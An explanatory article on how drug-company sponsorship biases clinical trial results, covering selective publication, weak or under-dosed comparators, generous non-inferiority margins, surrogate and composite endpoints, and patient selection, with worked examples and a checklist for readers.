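Oostrom told Drug Discovery News, in *Sponsorship effect*, that she initially suspected trial design. A company might enrol patients who respond best to its drug, or run the trial for a length of time that favours it. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, backed a trial of the herb St John's wort that found no benefit in major depression. An earlier review without company sponsorship had found that the herb helped in mild to moderately severe depression, and critics said the patients in Pfizer's trial were too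 ill for it to work.

To test for this, Oostrom used seven features of each trial to predict how well each drug should do in it: the number of patients, the trial's length, the dose, and the patients' age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate. She found that, on average, the features of companies' trials barely favoured the companies' own drugs. The predicted advantage was 4 percent of the sponsorship effect. But the confidence interval runs from −38 to 45 percent, so these features could explain nearly half the effect or could work against the sponsors. The published reports also give little information about other features, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

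The evidence for selective publication is stronger. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, which the earlier reviewers had obtained from regulators, registries and companies. When a drug's maker was involved, a trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published if the drug's lead was one standard deviation larger. When the maker was not involved, the difference was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

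How much of the sponsorship effect this explains depends on how many trials are still missing. Oostrom took 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010, and found results for only 23 percent of them in her data. That suggests about four trials for every one she could see. She then estimated the effect under three assumptions:

- If the 77 unpublished trials are the only ones missing from the journals, including them reduces the sponsorship effect by 20 percent.
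- If each of the 77 stands for four similar trials, the reduction is about 50 percent.
- If every trial in her data, published or not, is one of four, and all the missing ones resemble the 77, the reduction is about 90 percent.

The 90 percent figure is fragile because it depends on the registry listing every trial since 2005 and on Oostrom's data including every registered trial that will ever reach a journal. She also applies a ratio from 2006 to 2010 to trials going back to the 1970s. She counts each of the 77 unpublished trials 19 times, and these copies make up about three quarters of the treatment arms in the calculation.

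Which trials are copied matters a great deal, because the sponsorship effect is reversed in the unpublished trials, where companies' drugs did roughly 0.18 standard deviations worse than the same drugs without company involvement. That is what one would expect if companies publish favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones, but it also means that adding enough copies of these trials would erase any effect. The 20 percent figure uses only real trials and is probably too low, since others must have stayed hidden. Selective publication is still the best-supported explanation Oostrom offers, but we cannot tell from her data whether it accounts for a third of the effect or nearly all of it.

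### What the method leaves out by holding the comparator fixed

Oostrom compares a drug's results only across trials against the same rival, so her 4 percent figure leaves out the benefit of choosing a weak rival, along with the benefit of having a good drug. The figure could therefore understate how much companies gain from the way they design trials. If a company tests its drug only against the weakest competitor on the market, and a university repeats the comparison and gets the same result, her method will show no sponsorship effect.

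She examined the choice of comparator separately. For a given drug, the comparators in sponsored trials were 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in other trials. She measured each comparator's effectiveness by its results in other trials, so a poor result in the sponsored trial could not produce this difference. The advantage from choosing weak comparators is therefore separate from the 0.17 and adds to it, but the two figures can't be summed directly because they come from different calculations.

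Oostrom also concludes that companies test more effective drugs than governments and universities do, which supports the innocent explanation. When she ignores which drugs each trial compared, sponsored arms lead by 0.38 standard deviations, more than double the 0.17 she finds within pairs. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how much better the companies' drugs are, because the larger figure also reflects weaker comparators, and counting placebo arms as unsponsored inflates it.

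### The decline after journals required registration

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that investigators had not publicly registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom's sponsorship effect is 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to that year and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant difference. The effect disappears among registered trials, but they make up only 12 percent of her data and the contrast with unregistered trials is less certain.

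This fits the theory that selective publication causes most of the effect, since a company cannot easily hide a trial that everyone knows about. But a 2007 US law also required many trials to report their results, and attitudes to secrecy were changing around the same time. Part of the decline also seems to have come before the rule, because leaving out trials from before 1991 lowers the overall effect to 0.10. Registration alone also does not ensure that readers see the results, which were missing for most of the 163 registered trials. The rule probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the decline it caused.

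### Statins, where the gap seems to vanish

Oostrom's findings have to be weighed against studies that find no sponsorship effect. The best known concerns statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that raises the risk of heart disease. *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) examined 183 statin trials, 146 of them sponsored by industry. It used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons between drugs with indirect ones. For example, if one statin lowers cholesterol by 50 units more than placebo and another by 40, the first should lower it by about 10 units more than the second, even if no trial has compared the two.

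Naci and colleagues estimated the effect of each statin at each dose, then tested whether companies' own drugs did better than expected in trials those companies had sponsored. They found no clear sign of this. The average difference between industry and other trials was 1.77 mg/dL, with a 95% interval from 11.12 in one direction to 7.66 in the other. Statins typically lower LDL by several tens of mg/dL, so this interval rules out a very large bias but not a moderate one. Naci and colleagues rely more on a side-by-side comparison, in which statins at the same doses produced similar reductions regardless of who paid for the trial.

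An earlier study of the same class of drugs seems to contradict this. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. They treated the statin as the test drug, or the newer one if both drugs were statins. Among the 95 trials that declared industry funding, the odds of a significant result for the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker had funded the trial. The confidence interval is very wide, from 4 to 93, but even the low end would be a large effect.

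Both studies can be right, because Bero and colleagues counted which drugs won, while Naci and colleagues measured how far each dose lowered cholesterol. A company that tests a high dose of its own statin against a low dose of a rival's will usually win, and its cholesterol figures will be accurate. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 trials comparing statins, almost all of which used non-equivalent doses. Companies also chose which rival drugs to test against. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, funded every direct comparison of it with Pfizer's atorvastatin.

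The laboratory endpoint may help explain why the figures were accurate. A blood test leaves less room for judgement than a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's mood, and Naci and colleagues chose cholesterol partly for that reason. But if Oostrom is right that selective publication causes most of the effect she found, the endpoint is only part of the explanation, because a company can leave a disappointing cholesterol trial unpublished as easily as a depression trial.

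Statin makers probably had fewer disappointing trials to leave unpublished than antidepressant makers did. Cipriani and colleagues put the average benefit of antidepressants over placebo at 0.30 standard deviations. Trials in Oostrom's data averaged 100 patients per group. At that size, a drug with a true effect of 0.30 would miss statistical significance in more than four trials out of ten. Statins lower cholesterol so reliably that few trials against placebo would fail. Their effect at each dose is also well known, so an exaggerated figure would stand out.

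Cholesterol is only a surrogate for heart attacks and deaths. Naci and colleagues wanted to run the same test on deaths but could not, because industry had funded almost all the trials that reported them.

### Broader comparisons of similar trials

Other researchers have compared trials within the same meta-analysis, which usually means similar treatments for the same condition. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, commercially funded trials did not report significantly larger benefits. But in the studies that assessed the risk that the funder had influenced the trial, high-risk trials exaggerated the benefit by 12 percent on average (interval 3 to 21).

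That 12 percent applies to odds ratios and can matter more than it seems to. If low-risk trials show that a drug cuts the odds of a heart attack by 20 percent, high-risk trials would show a cut of about 30 percent, one and a half times as large. For a drug with a modest benefit, this difference is close in size to Oostrom's effect. A larger project by many of the same researchers, with 4,936 trials, has reported a preliminary estimate of 10 percent exaggeration in its largest dataset. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, stress that this is not the project's main analysis.

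Some findings that industry funding has no effect mean little because the studies included so few independent trials. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found no link between industry funding and the size of benefits, but only 12 percent of its trials lacked industry funding.

Cipriani and colleagues found no substantial link either, using many of the same antidepressant trials as Oostrom, but they too had few trials without industry funding. They also had unpublished information for about half of their trials, which should have removed some of the effect of selective publication. Yet they found that an antidepressant looked 1.18 times as effective when it was the new drug in a trial as when it was the older comparator. This could be sponsor bias, since the new drug is often the sponsor's, but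 it could also come from doctors' and patients' enthusiasm for a new drug.

### What the choice of drugs still explains

Better choice of drugs explains part of the raw gap in success rates between industry and other trials. Companies drop weak candidates before the expensive trials, and some statins at some doses work better than others. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own.

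A better choice of drugs cannot explain why the same psychiatric drug does better against the same rival when its maker is involved. A doctor reading an older published trial of an antidepressant could reasonably discount the reported advantage of the sponsor's drug by a third to a half. Oostrom estimates that if all 30 drugs in her data had looked 0.17 standard deviations less effective, US regulators might have approved 21 of them instead of 23. Kush Dhody, who runs a company that conducts trials for drug makers, cautioned in Drug Discovery News that results for psychiatric drugs may not carry over to other conditions. For a cholesterol trial, the statin evidence gives little reason to discount the measured drop in cholesterol, but good reason to check which rival drug the company chose and at what dose.

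## Checking the comparator

A company can make a favourable trial result much more likely before the first patient enrols. It can compare its product with a placebo, an outdated drug or a good drug at the wrong dose. It can also aim only to show that its product is not much worse than a rival, and decide how much worse is acceptable. Oostrom found that companies pick less effective competitors on average than other funders do, but an average doesn't show whether the comparison in a particular trial was fair, so the reader has to check.

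### Placebos and outdated treatments

A placebo is a fair comparator when doctors have nothing better to offer. When they do, beating a placebo shows that a drug works but not whether anyone should switch to it. Trials of abiraterone and enzalutamide, two hormone treatments for advanced prostate cancer, included both situations. The first trials compared them with placebo in men whose cancer had worsened after chemotherapy. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* calls that choice acceptable but debatable, because the alternatives at the time worked only modestly. Later trials again tested both drugs against placebo, this time in men who had not yet had chemotherapy, a choice the same paper judges inappropriate.

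Industry-funded trials use placebos more often than other trials do. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) examined trials of biologic drugs, which come from living organisms, published in three leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020. Of the 116 industry-funded trials, 79 (68 percent) used a placebo or no comparator, compared with 17 of the 35 others (49 percent). The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 78 percent, but its counts and statistical test fit 68.

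In *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*, Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013) looked at 228 registered drug trials for six psychiatric and neurological conditions in children. Only 8 percent of the trials with industry funding compared one drug with another, versus 17 percent of the rest. Selective publication cannot explain the difference, because the trials came from a registry and not from journals. Such comparisons were rare regardless of funding. Only 2 of the 38 trials for seizures made one, although ten new epilepsy drugs had reached the US market since 2000.

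In cancer trials, where giving only a placebo is often unethical, an outdated comparator is the more common problem. *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (Glaus, Meier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tislelizumab, an immunotherapy for oesophageal cancer. Patients in its trial's comparison group received one of three chemotherapy drugs. But Germany's Federal Joint Committee, the public body that decides which established treatment a new drug should be compared with, named another immunotherapy, nivolumab, as the right comparator.

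Estimates of how often this happens depend on the yardstick:

| Study | What it covered | How it judged the comparator | Share with a substandard comparator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 453 cancer trials approved in China, 2016–2021 | Guidelines published before the trial's ethical approval | 13% |
| Glaus and colleagues, cancer drugs | 110 uses of drugs approved in the US, 2010–2024 | The German committee's choice | 32%, for at least one group of patients |
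| Glaus and colleagues, all drugs | 321 uses of drugs approved in Europe, 2011–2024 | The German committee's choice | 42%, for at least one group of patients |

The lowest figure comes from the most forgiving method. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counted a comparator as suboptimal only if earlier guidelines did not recommend it or ranked another treatment higher. It then accepted the comparator in 24 doubtful cases because US regulators had approved it, or because American or later Chinese guidelines recommended it. The German committee judges a comparator when it assesses the drug, which can be years after the trial began, and by then a better treatment may have become available. The figures of 32 and 42 percent therefore include some trials that were fair when they started.

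The decline in appropriate comparators is harder to dismiss. In *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, the source of the table's last row, Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026) found that 78 percent of drug uses approved in Europe in 2011 and 2012 had an appropriate comparator for at least one group of patients, compared with 39 percent in 2023 and 2024. Part of the fall reflects a rise in single-arm trials, which give every patient the new drug and have no comparison group.

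An outdated comparator should make it easier for a trial to succeed, but the direct evidence for this is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, all 12 published trials with a suboptimal comparator met their primary endpoint, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce.

### The right drug at the wrong dose

A rival drug will work less well than it should if the dose is too low, and will cause more side effects if the dose is too high. Raising the dose too quickly may also cause more side effects. Raising it too slowly delays the benefit, which matters in a trial lasting only a few weeks.

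The best-known evidence comes from trials of the newer antipsychotics. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared these drugs with one another, 33 of them with company funding. They masked the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, and two doctors who did not know the funders judged which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors judged that 27 of the 30 abstracts, or 90 percent, favoured the sponsor's drug.

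The paper's title describes an absurd result. If olanzapine is better than risperidone, and risperidone is better than quetiapine, then quetiapine cannot also be better than olanzapine for the same patients and the same outcome. Not all 27 were clear wins, though, because Heres and colleagues also counted an abstract for the sponsor if it described the two drugs as about equal but reported some minor advantage for the sponsor's drug.

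Two of the researchers then read the full reports, this time knowing who had paid, and looked for features that could have helped the sponsor. Doses were prominent among them:

- Risperidone too high. By the mid-1990s, studies had shown that 4 to 8 mg a day was best and that higher doses added movement problems without working better. Its own maker's trials used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors consistently used more, and several of their trials allowed up to 12 mg.
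- Olanzapine too low. Trials against aripiprazole and ziprasidone capped it at 15 mg a day, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg.
- Clozapine too low. In some trials patients averaged less than 400 mg a day, although the hardest-to-treat patients had done well on 600 or even 900 mg.
- Unequal starts. Doctors have to raise risperidone and clozapine in steps, but can start olanzapine at a full dose, so in a short trial olanzapine has longer to work.

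Heres and colleagues also blamed the choice of patients, the statistics and selective reporting. They stress that they could not prove any of these features changed a result, because that would require rerunning the trial without the fault. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think companies had set out to mislead. Many small choices that each seem defensible could add up to a 90 percent success rate.

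The head-to-head statin trials, which rarely matched the doses of rival drugs, show a similar pattern. Bero and colleagues found an odds ratio of 35 (interval 7 to 168) for conclusions favouring the test drug when its maker funded the trial, compared with 20 for favourable results. If 20 of every 100 trials with other industry funding reached conclusions favouring the test drug, an odds ratio of 35 would mean that about 90 of every 100 trials funded by its maker did. The low end of the interval would mean about 64.

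Those figures compare one company's trials with another's. When Bero and colleagues compared all industry-funded statin trials with all the rest, they found no significant difference. The test drug was usually the newer one, and its maker and the maker of the older drug had opposite interests in the result, so their biases tended to offset each other when their trials were grouped together. Knowing that industry had paid for a statin trial was therefore of little use without knowing which company had paid.

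Comparator doses do not fully explain why trials favour the sponsor's drug. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* (Rattinger and Bero, 2009) covers 61 trials of two diabetes drugs, the glitazones. In 30 of the 33 trials that compared a glitazone with another drug, the other drug's dose was within the standard range. Yet the conclusions favoured the glitazone in 26 of 30 trials funded by its maker, and in only 1 of 6 funded by a competitor.

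### Non-inferiority and the size of the margin

Most trials test whether a new treatment is better than the comparator. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether it is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. This can be sensible, because a drug that works about as well as the old one may be safer, cheaper or easier to take. But the sponsor usually proposes the margin, and almost any treatment can pass if the margin is wide enough.

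Suppose that 14 of every 100 heart attack survivors on placebo die or have another attack within two years, compared with 10 of every 100 on the established drug. The drug therefore prevents 4 of these events per 100 patients. A company gives its new pill to 2,000 patients and the established drug to another 2,000, with a non-inferiority margin of 3 extra events per 100.

The trial ends with 220 events on the new pill (11 percent) and 200 on the old drug (10 percent). The new pill is 1 percentage point worse, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 points better to 2.9 points worse. The worst plausible result is within the 3-point margin, so the company can call its pill non-inferior. But a pill that was really 2.9 points worse would have lost almost three quarters of the old drug's benefit.

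Regulators recommend a stricter margin, which requires a new treatment to keep more than half of the old one's advantage over placebo (Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2024, *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*). Here the margin would have to be below 2 points, and the trial would fail. Even a strict margin permits some loss, and losses can accumulate if each new drug only needs to be non-inferior to the one before it.

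Some of the antipsychotic trials had much looser margins. Heres and colleagues criticise two that would have accepted a drug achieving just over 60 percent of its rival's improvement in symptoms. Patients on placebo often improve too. If symptom scores fell by 20 points on the rival drug and 12 on placebo, a new drug could pass with a fall of just over 12 points, which is barely better than placebo.

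A margin can also become too generous when patients do better than the sponsor expected. CLASP IID compared two devices for repairing a leaking heart valve. Its investigators expected 25 percent of patients in the comparison group to have a serious complication, and set a margin of 15 percentage points. That allowed the new device a rate of 40 percent, or 1.6 times the expected rate. Only 3 of 63 comparison patients (4.8 percent) had a complication, so the same margin allowed the new device about four times the comparison group's rate.

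Greco and colleagues recalculated the margin by keeping the original ratio of 1.6, which gave 2.9 points. The confidence interval included the new device being up to 5.1 points worse, so the device passed the original test easily but failed the recalculated one. Its complication rate was slightly lower, at 4 of 117, but the trial was too small to rule out that it was meaningfully worse.

Greco and colleagues did the same for 48 comparisons in 45 heart trials. Of 42 claims of non-inferiority, 10 no longer held, and none of those 10 articles included a warning in its conclusions. Changing a margin after the results are known has its own risks, and the group does not recommend its method as a general rule. A sponsor can avoid the problem by defining the margin as a ratio from the start, which regulators prefer when event rates are hard to predict.

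Companies that run non-inferiority trials almost always get the result they want. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, Flacco and colleagues (2015) examined 319 trials from 2011 that compared two or more active treatments in at least 100 patients. They grouped non-inferiority trials with equivalence trials, which test whether two treatments differ by less than a set margin in either direction. Of the 57 industry-funded trials in this combined group, 55 (96 percent) had a favourable result. Their totals imply that 20 of the other 28 (71 percent) did too.

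Flacco and colleagues could not tell how much of this success came from generous margins and how much from better drugs, better-run trials or the disappearance of failed trials. Companies with opposing interests rarely shared a trial. Of 182 industry-funded trials, 23 had more than one company behind them, and only 3 of those compared one funder's drug with another's. The other 179 trials had no rival funder who could object to the dose or the margin.

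### Why the monitoring committee has nothing to report

In the trial that tests the heart pill against half the usual dose of the established drug, the monitoring committee would see fewer deaths and heart attacks on the new pill and no unexpected harms, so it would have good reason to recommend continuing the trial.

The committee can compare only the groups in the trial. No group is taking the full dose, so the interim data can't show how patients would have done on it. If the new pill's lead is large enough, the committee may recommend stopping early for benefit, which would give the company its favourable result sooner.

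When the rival drug's dose is too high, the evidence is easier to see because the comparison group has more side effects. It is also easier to misread, because those side effects make the new drug look better. If they are dangerous, the committee can recommend a lower dose on safety grounds. If they are only unpleasant, it will probably let the trial continue, and the article can later report that patients tolerated the new drug better.

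A monitoring committee member who knows the field might spot the wrong comparator dose in the protocol. But a firewall around the interim results doesn't help, because the evidence of the problem is in the protocol and in other trials.

### How to check a comparison

Outsiders can find most of that information too. For a published trial, a reader can take these steps:

1. Find the date when the trial began enrolling, which is usually in its registry entry, and look up the treatment guidelines published shortly before. Check whether they recommended the comparator for these patients, at this stage of the disease, and whether they ranked another treatment higher.
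2. Compare the doses of both drugs with their labels. Look at the permitted range, the average dose patients actually took, and how quickly doctors raised it.
3. In a non-inferiority trial, find the margin and compare it with the old drug's benefit over placebo in earlier trials. If the margin is more than half of that benefit, it is too generous. Check also whether the comparison group had far fewer events than the sponsor expected.
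4. Ask who gains from the margin. If the new drug has fewer side effects or costs less, patients may be glad to accept a small loss of benefit. If it offers nothing in return, only the company gains.

The first step is quicker for drugs sold in Germany, because the Federal Joint Committee's public reports name the appropriate comparator for each group of patients. A reader still has to check whether that comparator was already standard when the trial began. Ratings in treatment guidelines are less helpful. Glaus and colleagues checked the cancer drugs in their study against the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, which are widely used in the United States. On average, 46 percent of patient groups with an appropriate comparator received the top rating, compared with 40 percent of those with an inappropriate one.

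Checking a comparator's dose against its label also has limits. According to Psychiatric Times' *olanzapine versus risperidone rematch*, researchers at Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, defended a risperidone range of 4 to 12 mg in one of the company's trials because it matched the FDA-approved label. They added that the average dose in practice was 7.2 mg, within the range later research supported. Their defence was reasonable, especially as Heres and colleagues thought the evidence against higher doses was probably not yet available when Lilly planned its earliest trials. But the 4 mg minimum still prevented doctors from going lower for patients with side effects. A better test than the label is the dose the comparator's own maker uses in its trials, which for risperidone was 2 to 6 mg.

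### What can restrain the choice

Regulators are in the best position to object to a poor comparator, because companies often ask for their advice on a protocol before a large trial begins. Heres and colleagues wanted regulators to correct obvious flaws in doses at that point. In November 2021 China's regulator advised companies to choose comparators that reflect the best current treatment. That year 20 percent of the cancer trials in Zhang and colleagues' sample had a suboptimal comparator, the highest share in six years. The advice came too late to affect most of those trials.

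Companies have a strong reply to complaints about placebos, which is that regulators often ask for them. Regulators mainly want to know whether a drug works at all, and comparing it with another drug may not show this. If two antidepressants do equally well, both may have worked, or neither may have worked and the patients recovered on their own. A placebo group distinguishes these cases. The second is a real possibility because even effective antidepressants often fail to beat placebo in a single trial.

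A placebo is therefore not in itself a sign of sponsor bias. A trial with three groups (the new drug, the old drug and a placebo) could answer the regulator's question and help doctors choose between the two drugs, but it needs more patients and would be unethical where going without treatment is dangerous. The reply also does not justify giving patients a rival drug at half its usual dose.

The *Declaration of Helsinki*, an international code for medical research, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, where one exists. Ethics committees still approve some weak comparisons, including all 60 trials that Zhang and colleagues judged substandard, in which about 18,600 people were due to take part. A committee that reviews trials from every branch of medicine may not know that the guidelines for one type of cancer changed last year.

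Health technology assessment, in which public bodies judge whether a new drug is worth paying for, gives companies a financial reason to choose an appropriate comparator. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee names the comparator, a scientific institute checks whether the company's trials used it, and the findings inform price negotiations. A company that used the wrong comparator should find it harder to justify a high price, but whether it does is unknown, and Glaus and colleagues call for research on the question. The fall from 78 to 39 percent happened while this system operated, so any restraint it provides has not been enough to reverse the trend.

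Publicly funded head-to-head trials avoid the sponsor's choice of comparator. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, trials with only non-profit funding favoured the new treatment 59 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent for industry-funded trials. But the non-profit trials enrolled only 15 percent of the patients, and Heres and colleagues doubted that public money would ever cover all the comparisons doctors need. Independent researchers can also choose the wrong dose.

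Heres and colleagues suggested that before a head-to-head trial, the sponsor could ask the rival company to propose the dose of its own drug and how quickly to raise it. The rival knows its drug best and has reason to object to a dose that would make it look bad. If the rival refused, the sponsor could ask outside experts and name them in the article, so that readers would know who had chosen the dose.

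## Checking the endpoint, the patients and the length of follow-up

A trial with a fair comparator can still tilt towards its sponsor through its endpoint, its patients and its length of follow-up, which the sponsor settles in the protocol before any data exist. (Switching endpoints after seeing the data is a fault of the analysis.)

### What a surrogate endpoint can miss

A trial might need three months and a few hundred patients to show that the heart pill lowers cholesterol, but it would need years and thousands of patients to show that the pill prevents deaths. The short trial is a good substitute only if lowering cholesterol with this pill also lowers the risk of death. A marker such as cholesterol can improve while patients do not, much as lowering a fever does not cure the infection. A drug may also correct only one of a disease's several causes, or do harm that the marker does not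 reflect.

Sometimes a later trial does not reproduce the surrogate result itself. In 2011 the FDA approved hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to prevent premature birth, because it seemed to reduce births before a set week of pregnancy. The agency's statistician had worried that there was no second trial. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, describes how a confirmatory trial in 2019 found no clinical benefit and no fall in early births. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, 12 years after granting it.

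### Do surrogates explain the companies' better results?

*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) covers two-group trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival, published in three leading medical journals between 2013 and September 2015. There were 509 of these trials, by coincidence the same number as in Oostrom's data. Companies alone funded 148, non-profit bodies alone funded 244, and both together funded 117.

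Each trial's odds ratio compares the odds of a good outcome on the new treatment with the odds in the control group. It is calculated from numbers of patients, unlike the odds ratios in the earlier reviews, which were calculated from numbers of trials. The average was 1.92 (interval 1.72 to 2.14) in company-funded trials, 1.32 (1.26 to 1.39) in non-profit trials and 1.34 in jointly funded ones. If 50 of every 100 control patients did well, about 66 of every 100 would do well on the new treatment in a company-funded trial and 57 in a non-profit one.

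The gap came from drug trials, and it was widest where the endpoint was a surrogate:

| Endpoint in drug trials | Odds ratio, company-funded (trials) | Odds ratio, non-profit (trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical, such as death or symptoms | 1.55, interval 1.43 to 1.67 (86) | 1.29, interval 1.18 to 1.43 (82) |
| Surrogate | 4.10, interval 2.64 to 6.37 (31) | 1.66, interval 1.11 to 2.47 (11) |

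Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado conclude that the difference is associated mainly with surrogate endpoints. These figures fit that conclusion, since the companies' odds ratio is about 2.5 times the non-profit one for surrogates and 1.2 times for clinical endpoints. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also report no difference between funders on clinical endpoints, which doesn't fit the figures. The two intervals in the first row barely touch, and a standard test on them gives a p-value of about 0.004.

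The error matters because the paper uses the supposed equality to argue that companies do not have more effective drugs, and its data do not rule out that they do. The trials tested different drugs for different diseases, their results varied widely, and only 11 non-profit drug trials used a surrogate endpoint. Companies may have been testing drugs that strongly change laboratory values.

It is also unclear whether companies choose surrogates more often than non-profit funders do. Across all 509 trials, the shares using surrogates were similar, at 26 percent for companies and 20 percent for non-profit funders, but the counts in the table give 26 and 12 percent for drug trials alone. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* (Grey, Grey and Bolland, 2018) found no link between surrogate use and sponsorship in 360 trials, 62 percent of which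 had a surrogate as their primary outcome. That share is higher partly because the study was not limited to yes-or-no outcomes, and many surrogates, such as blood pressure, are measured on a scale.

Readers have reason to distrust the size of a surrogate effect. An odds ratio of 4 for a laboratory value is weak evidence of how much longer or better patients will live. A trial of the same drug with a clinical endpoint, if one exists, is much stronger evidence.

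### How often patients turn out to benefit

The FDA accepts surrogates by two routes. Since 1992 it has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if the drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. According to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, 9 of the 55 novel drugs approved in 2023 took this route. A surrogate can also support traditional approval if it is "known" to predict benefit, so counting only accelerated approvals understates how much the FDA relies on surrogates.

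Regulators rely on surrogate endpoints most for cancer drugs. The usual surrogates are the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and progression-free survival, which is the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites a study of US cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012, which found that 67 percent relied on a surrogate. After a further four and a half years, the drugs in 86 percent of those approvals had either shown no gain in survival or had an unknown effect on it. *Assessment of Surrogate End Point Trends in Clinical Trials* reports that surrogates supported 89 of 135 cancer approvals (66 percent) in Japan from 2016 to 2020.

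Confirmatory trials often do not establish whether a drug extends survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 of these trials, of which 34 showed a survival benefit. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early through accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 80 percent took them for uses that the FDA later moved to regular approval, but only 45 percent took them for uses shown to extend survival. This gap is possible because the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial too. A reader told that a trial "confirmed" a drug's benefit should therefore check what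 the trial measured. Some drugs not shown to extend survival may still do so, because a trial can be too small to detect the effect.

### When one component drives a composite

A composite endpoint counts several outcomes as one. Suppose the protocol for the heart pill counts a death, a heart attack or a hospital admission for chest pain, whichever comes first. With 2,000 patients in each group, the trial ends like this:

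| First event | New pill | Established drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 82 | 80 |
| Heart attack | 118 | 120 |
| Admission for chest pain | 120 | 200 |
| Any of the three | 320 | 400 |

The company can accurately report that its pill cut the risk of death, heart attack or hospital admission by 20 percent, with a p-value of about 0.001. But each group had a total of 200 deaths and heart attacks. The whole benefit is in admissions, which matter less to patients and depend partly on a doctor's judgement.

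Even the separate rows can undercount deaths, because a patient admitted in March who dies in June appears only under admissions. The reader should look for the total number of each outcome, including those that followed another outcome.

Composite endpoints are useful because counting more events makes a smaller trial possible. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction, a trial that counted only deaths and heart attacks would need about 4,300 patients per group. If the drug reduced hospital admissions by as much, including them would lower that number to about 1,900. Combining outcomes is reasonable when they are similarly important and the drug affects them all similarly. Progression-free survival often doesn't meet these conditions, since a drug can delay tumour growth on a scan without postponing death.

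### Which patients enter, and who leaves before the start

A sponsor can legitimately choose patients whom its drug is likely to help. Biogen did so with aducanumab, an antibody that removes clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) explains that some earlier antibody trials had enrolled people without amyloid, who therefore did not have the disease. Biogen enrolled only people whose brain scans showed amyloid.

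The company also excluded people with more than four tiny bleeds in the brain and those taking blood thinners, apart from low-dose aspirin. Aducanumab can cause brain swelling and bleeding, so these exclusions protected patients, but they also mean that the trials' safety figures come from people at lower risk. About 35 percent of patients on the high dose developed swelling, mostly without symptoms. The trials cannot show how the excluded patients would have fared.

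Aducanumab's first US label covered Alzheimer's disease at any stage. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) notes that the FDA narrowed it to early disease a month later but still did not specify a test for amyloid. Only 3 percent of the trials' patients were Hispanic and fewer than 1 percent were Black, although both groups have higher rates of the disease. Comparing the entry criteria with the label is a quick way to find such gaps.

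A run-in period selects patients more aggressively. Before randomisation, every patient takes the drug for a few weeks, and the investigators drop those who cannot tolerate it or do not improve. Suppose 1,000 people start the heart pill and 250 stop because of side effects. The company randomises the other 750, and 5 percent of those assigned to the pill stop later for the same reason. The article can report a 5 percent dropout rate from side effects. But for someone starting the pill, the risk is about 29 percent, because 25 percent stop during the run-in and 5 percent of the rest stop later.

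In a placebo run-in, everyone takes a dummy pill before the main trial, and the investigators remove patients who improve on it. If those patients would also have improved on placebo in the main trial, removing them increases the drug's advantage over placebo.

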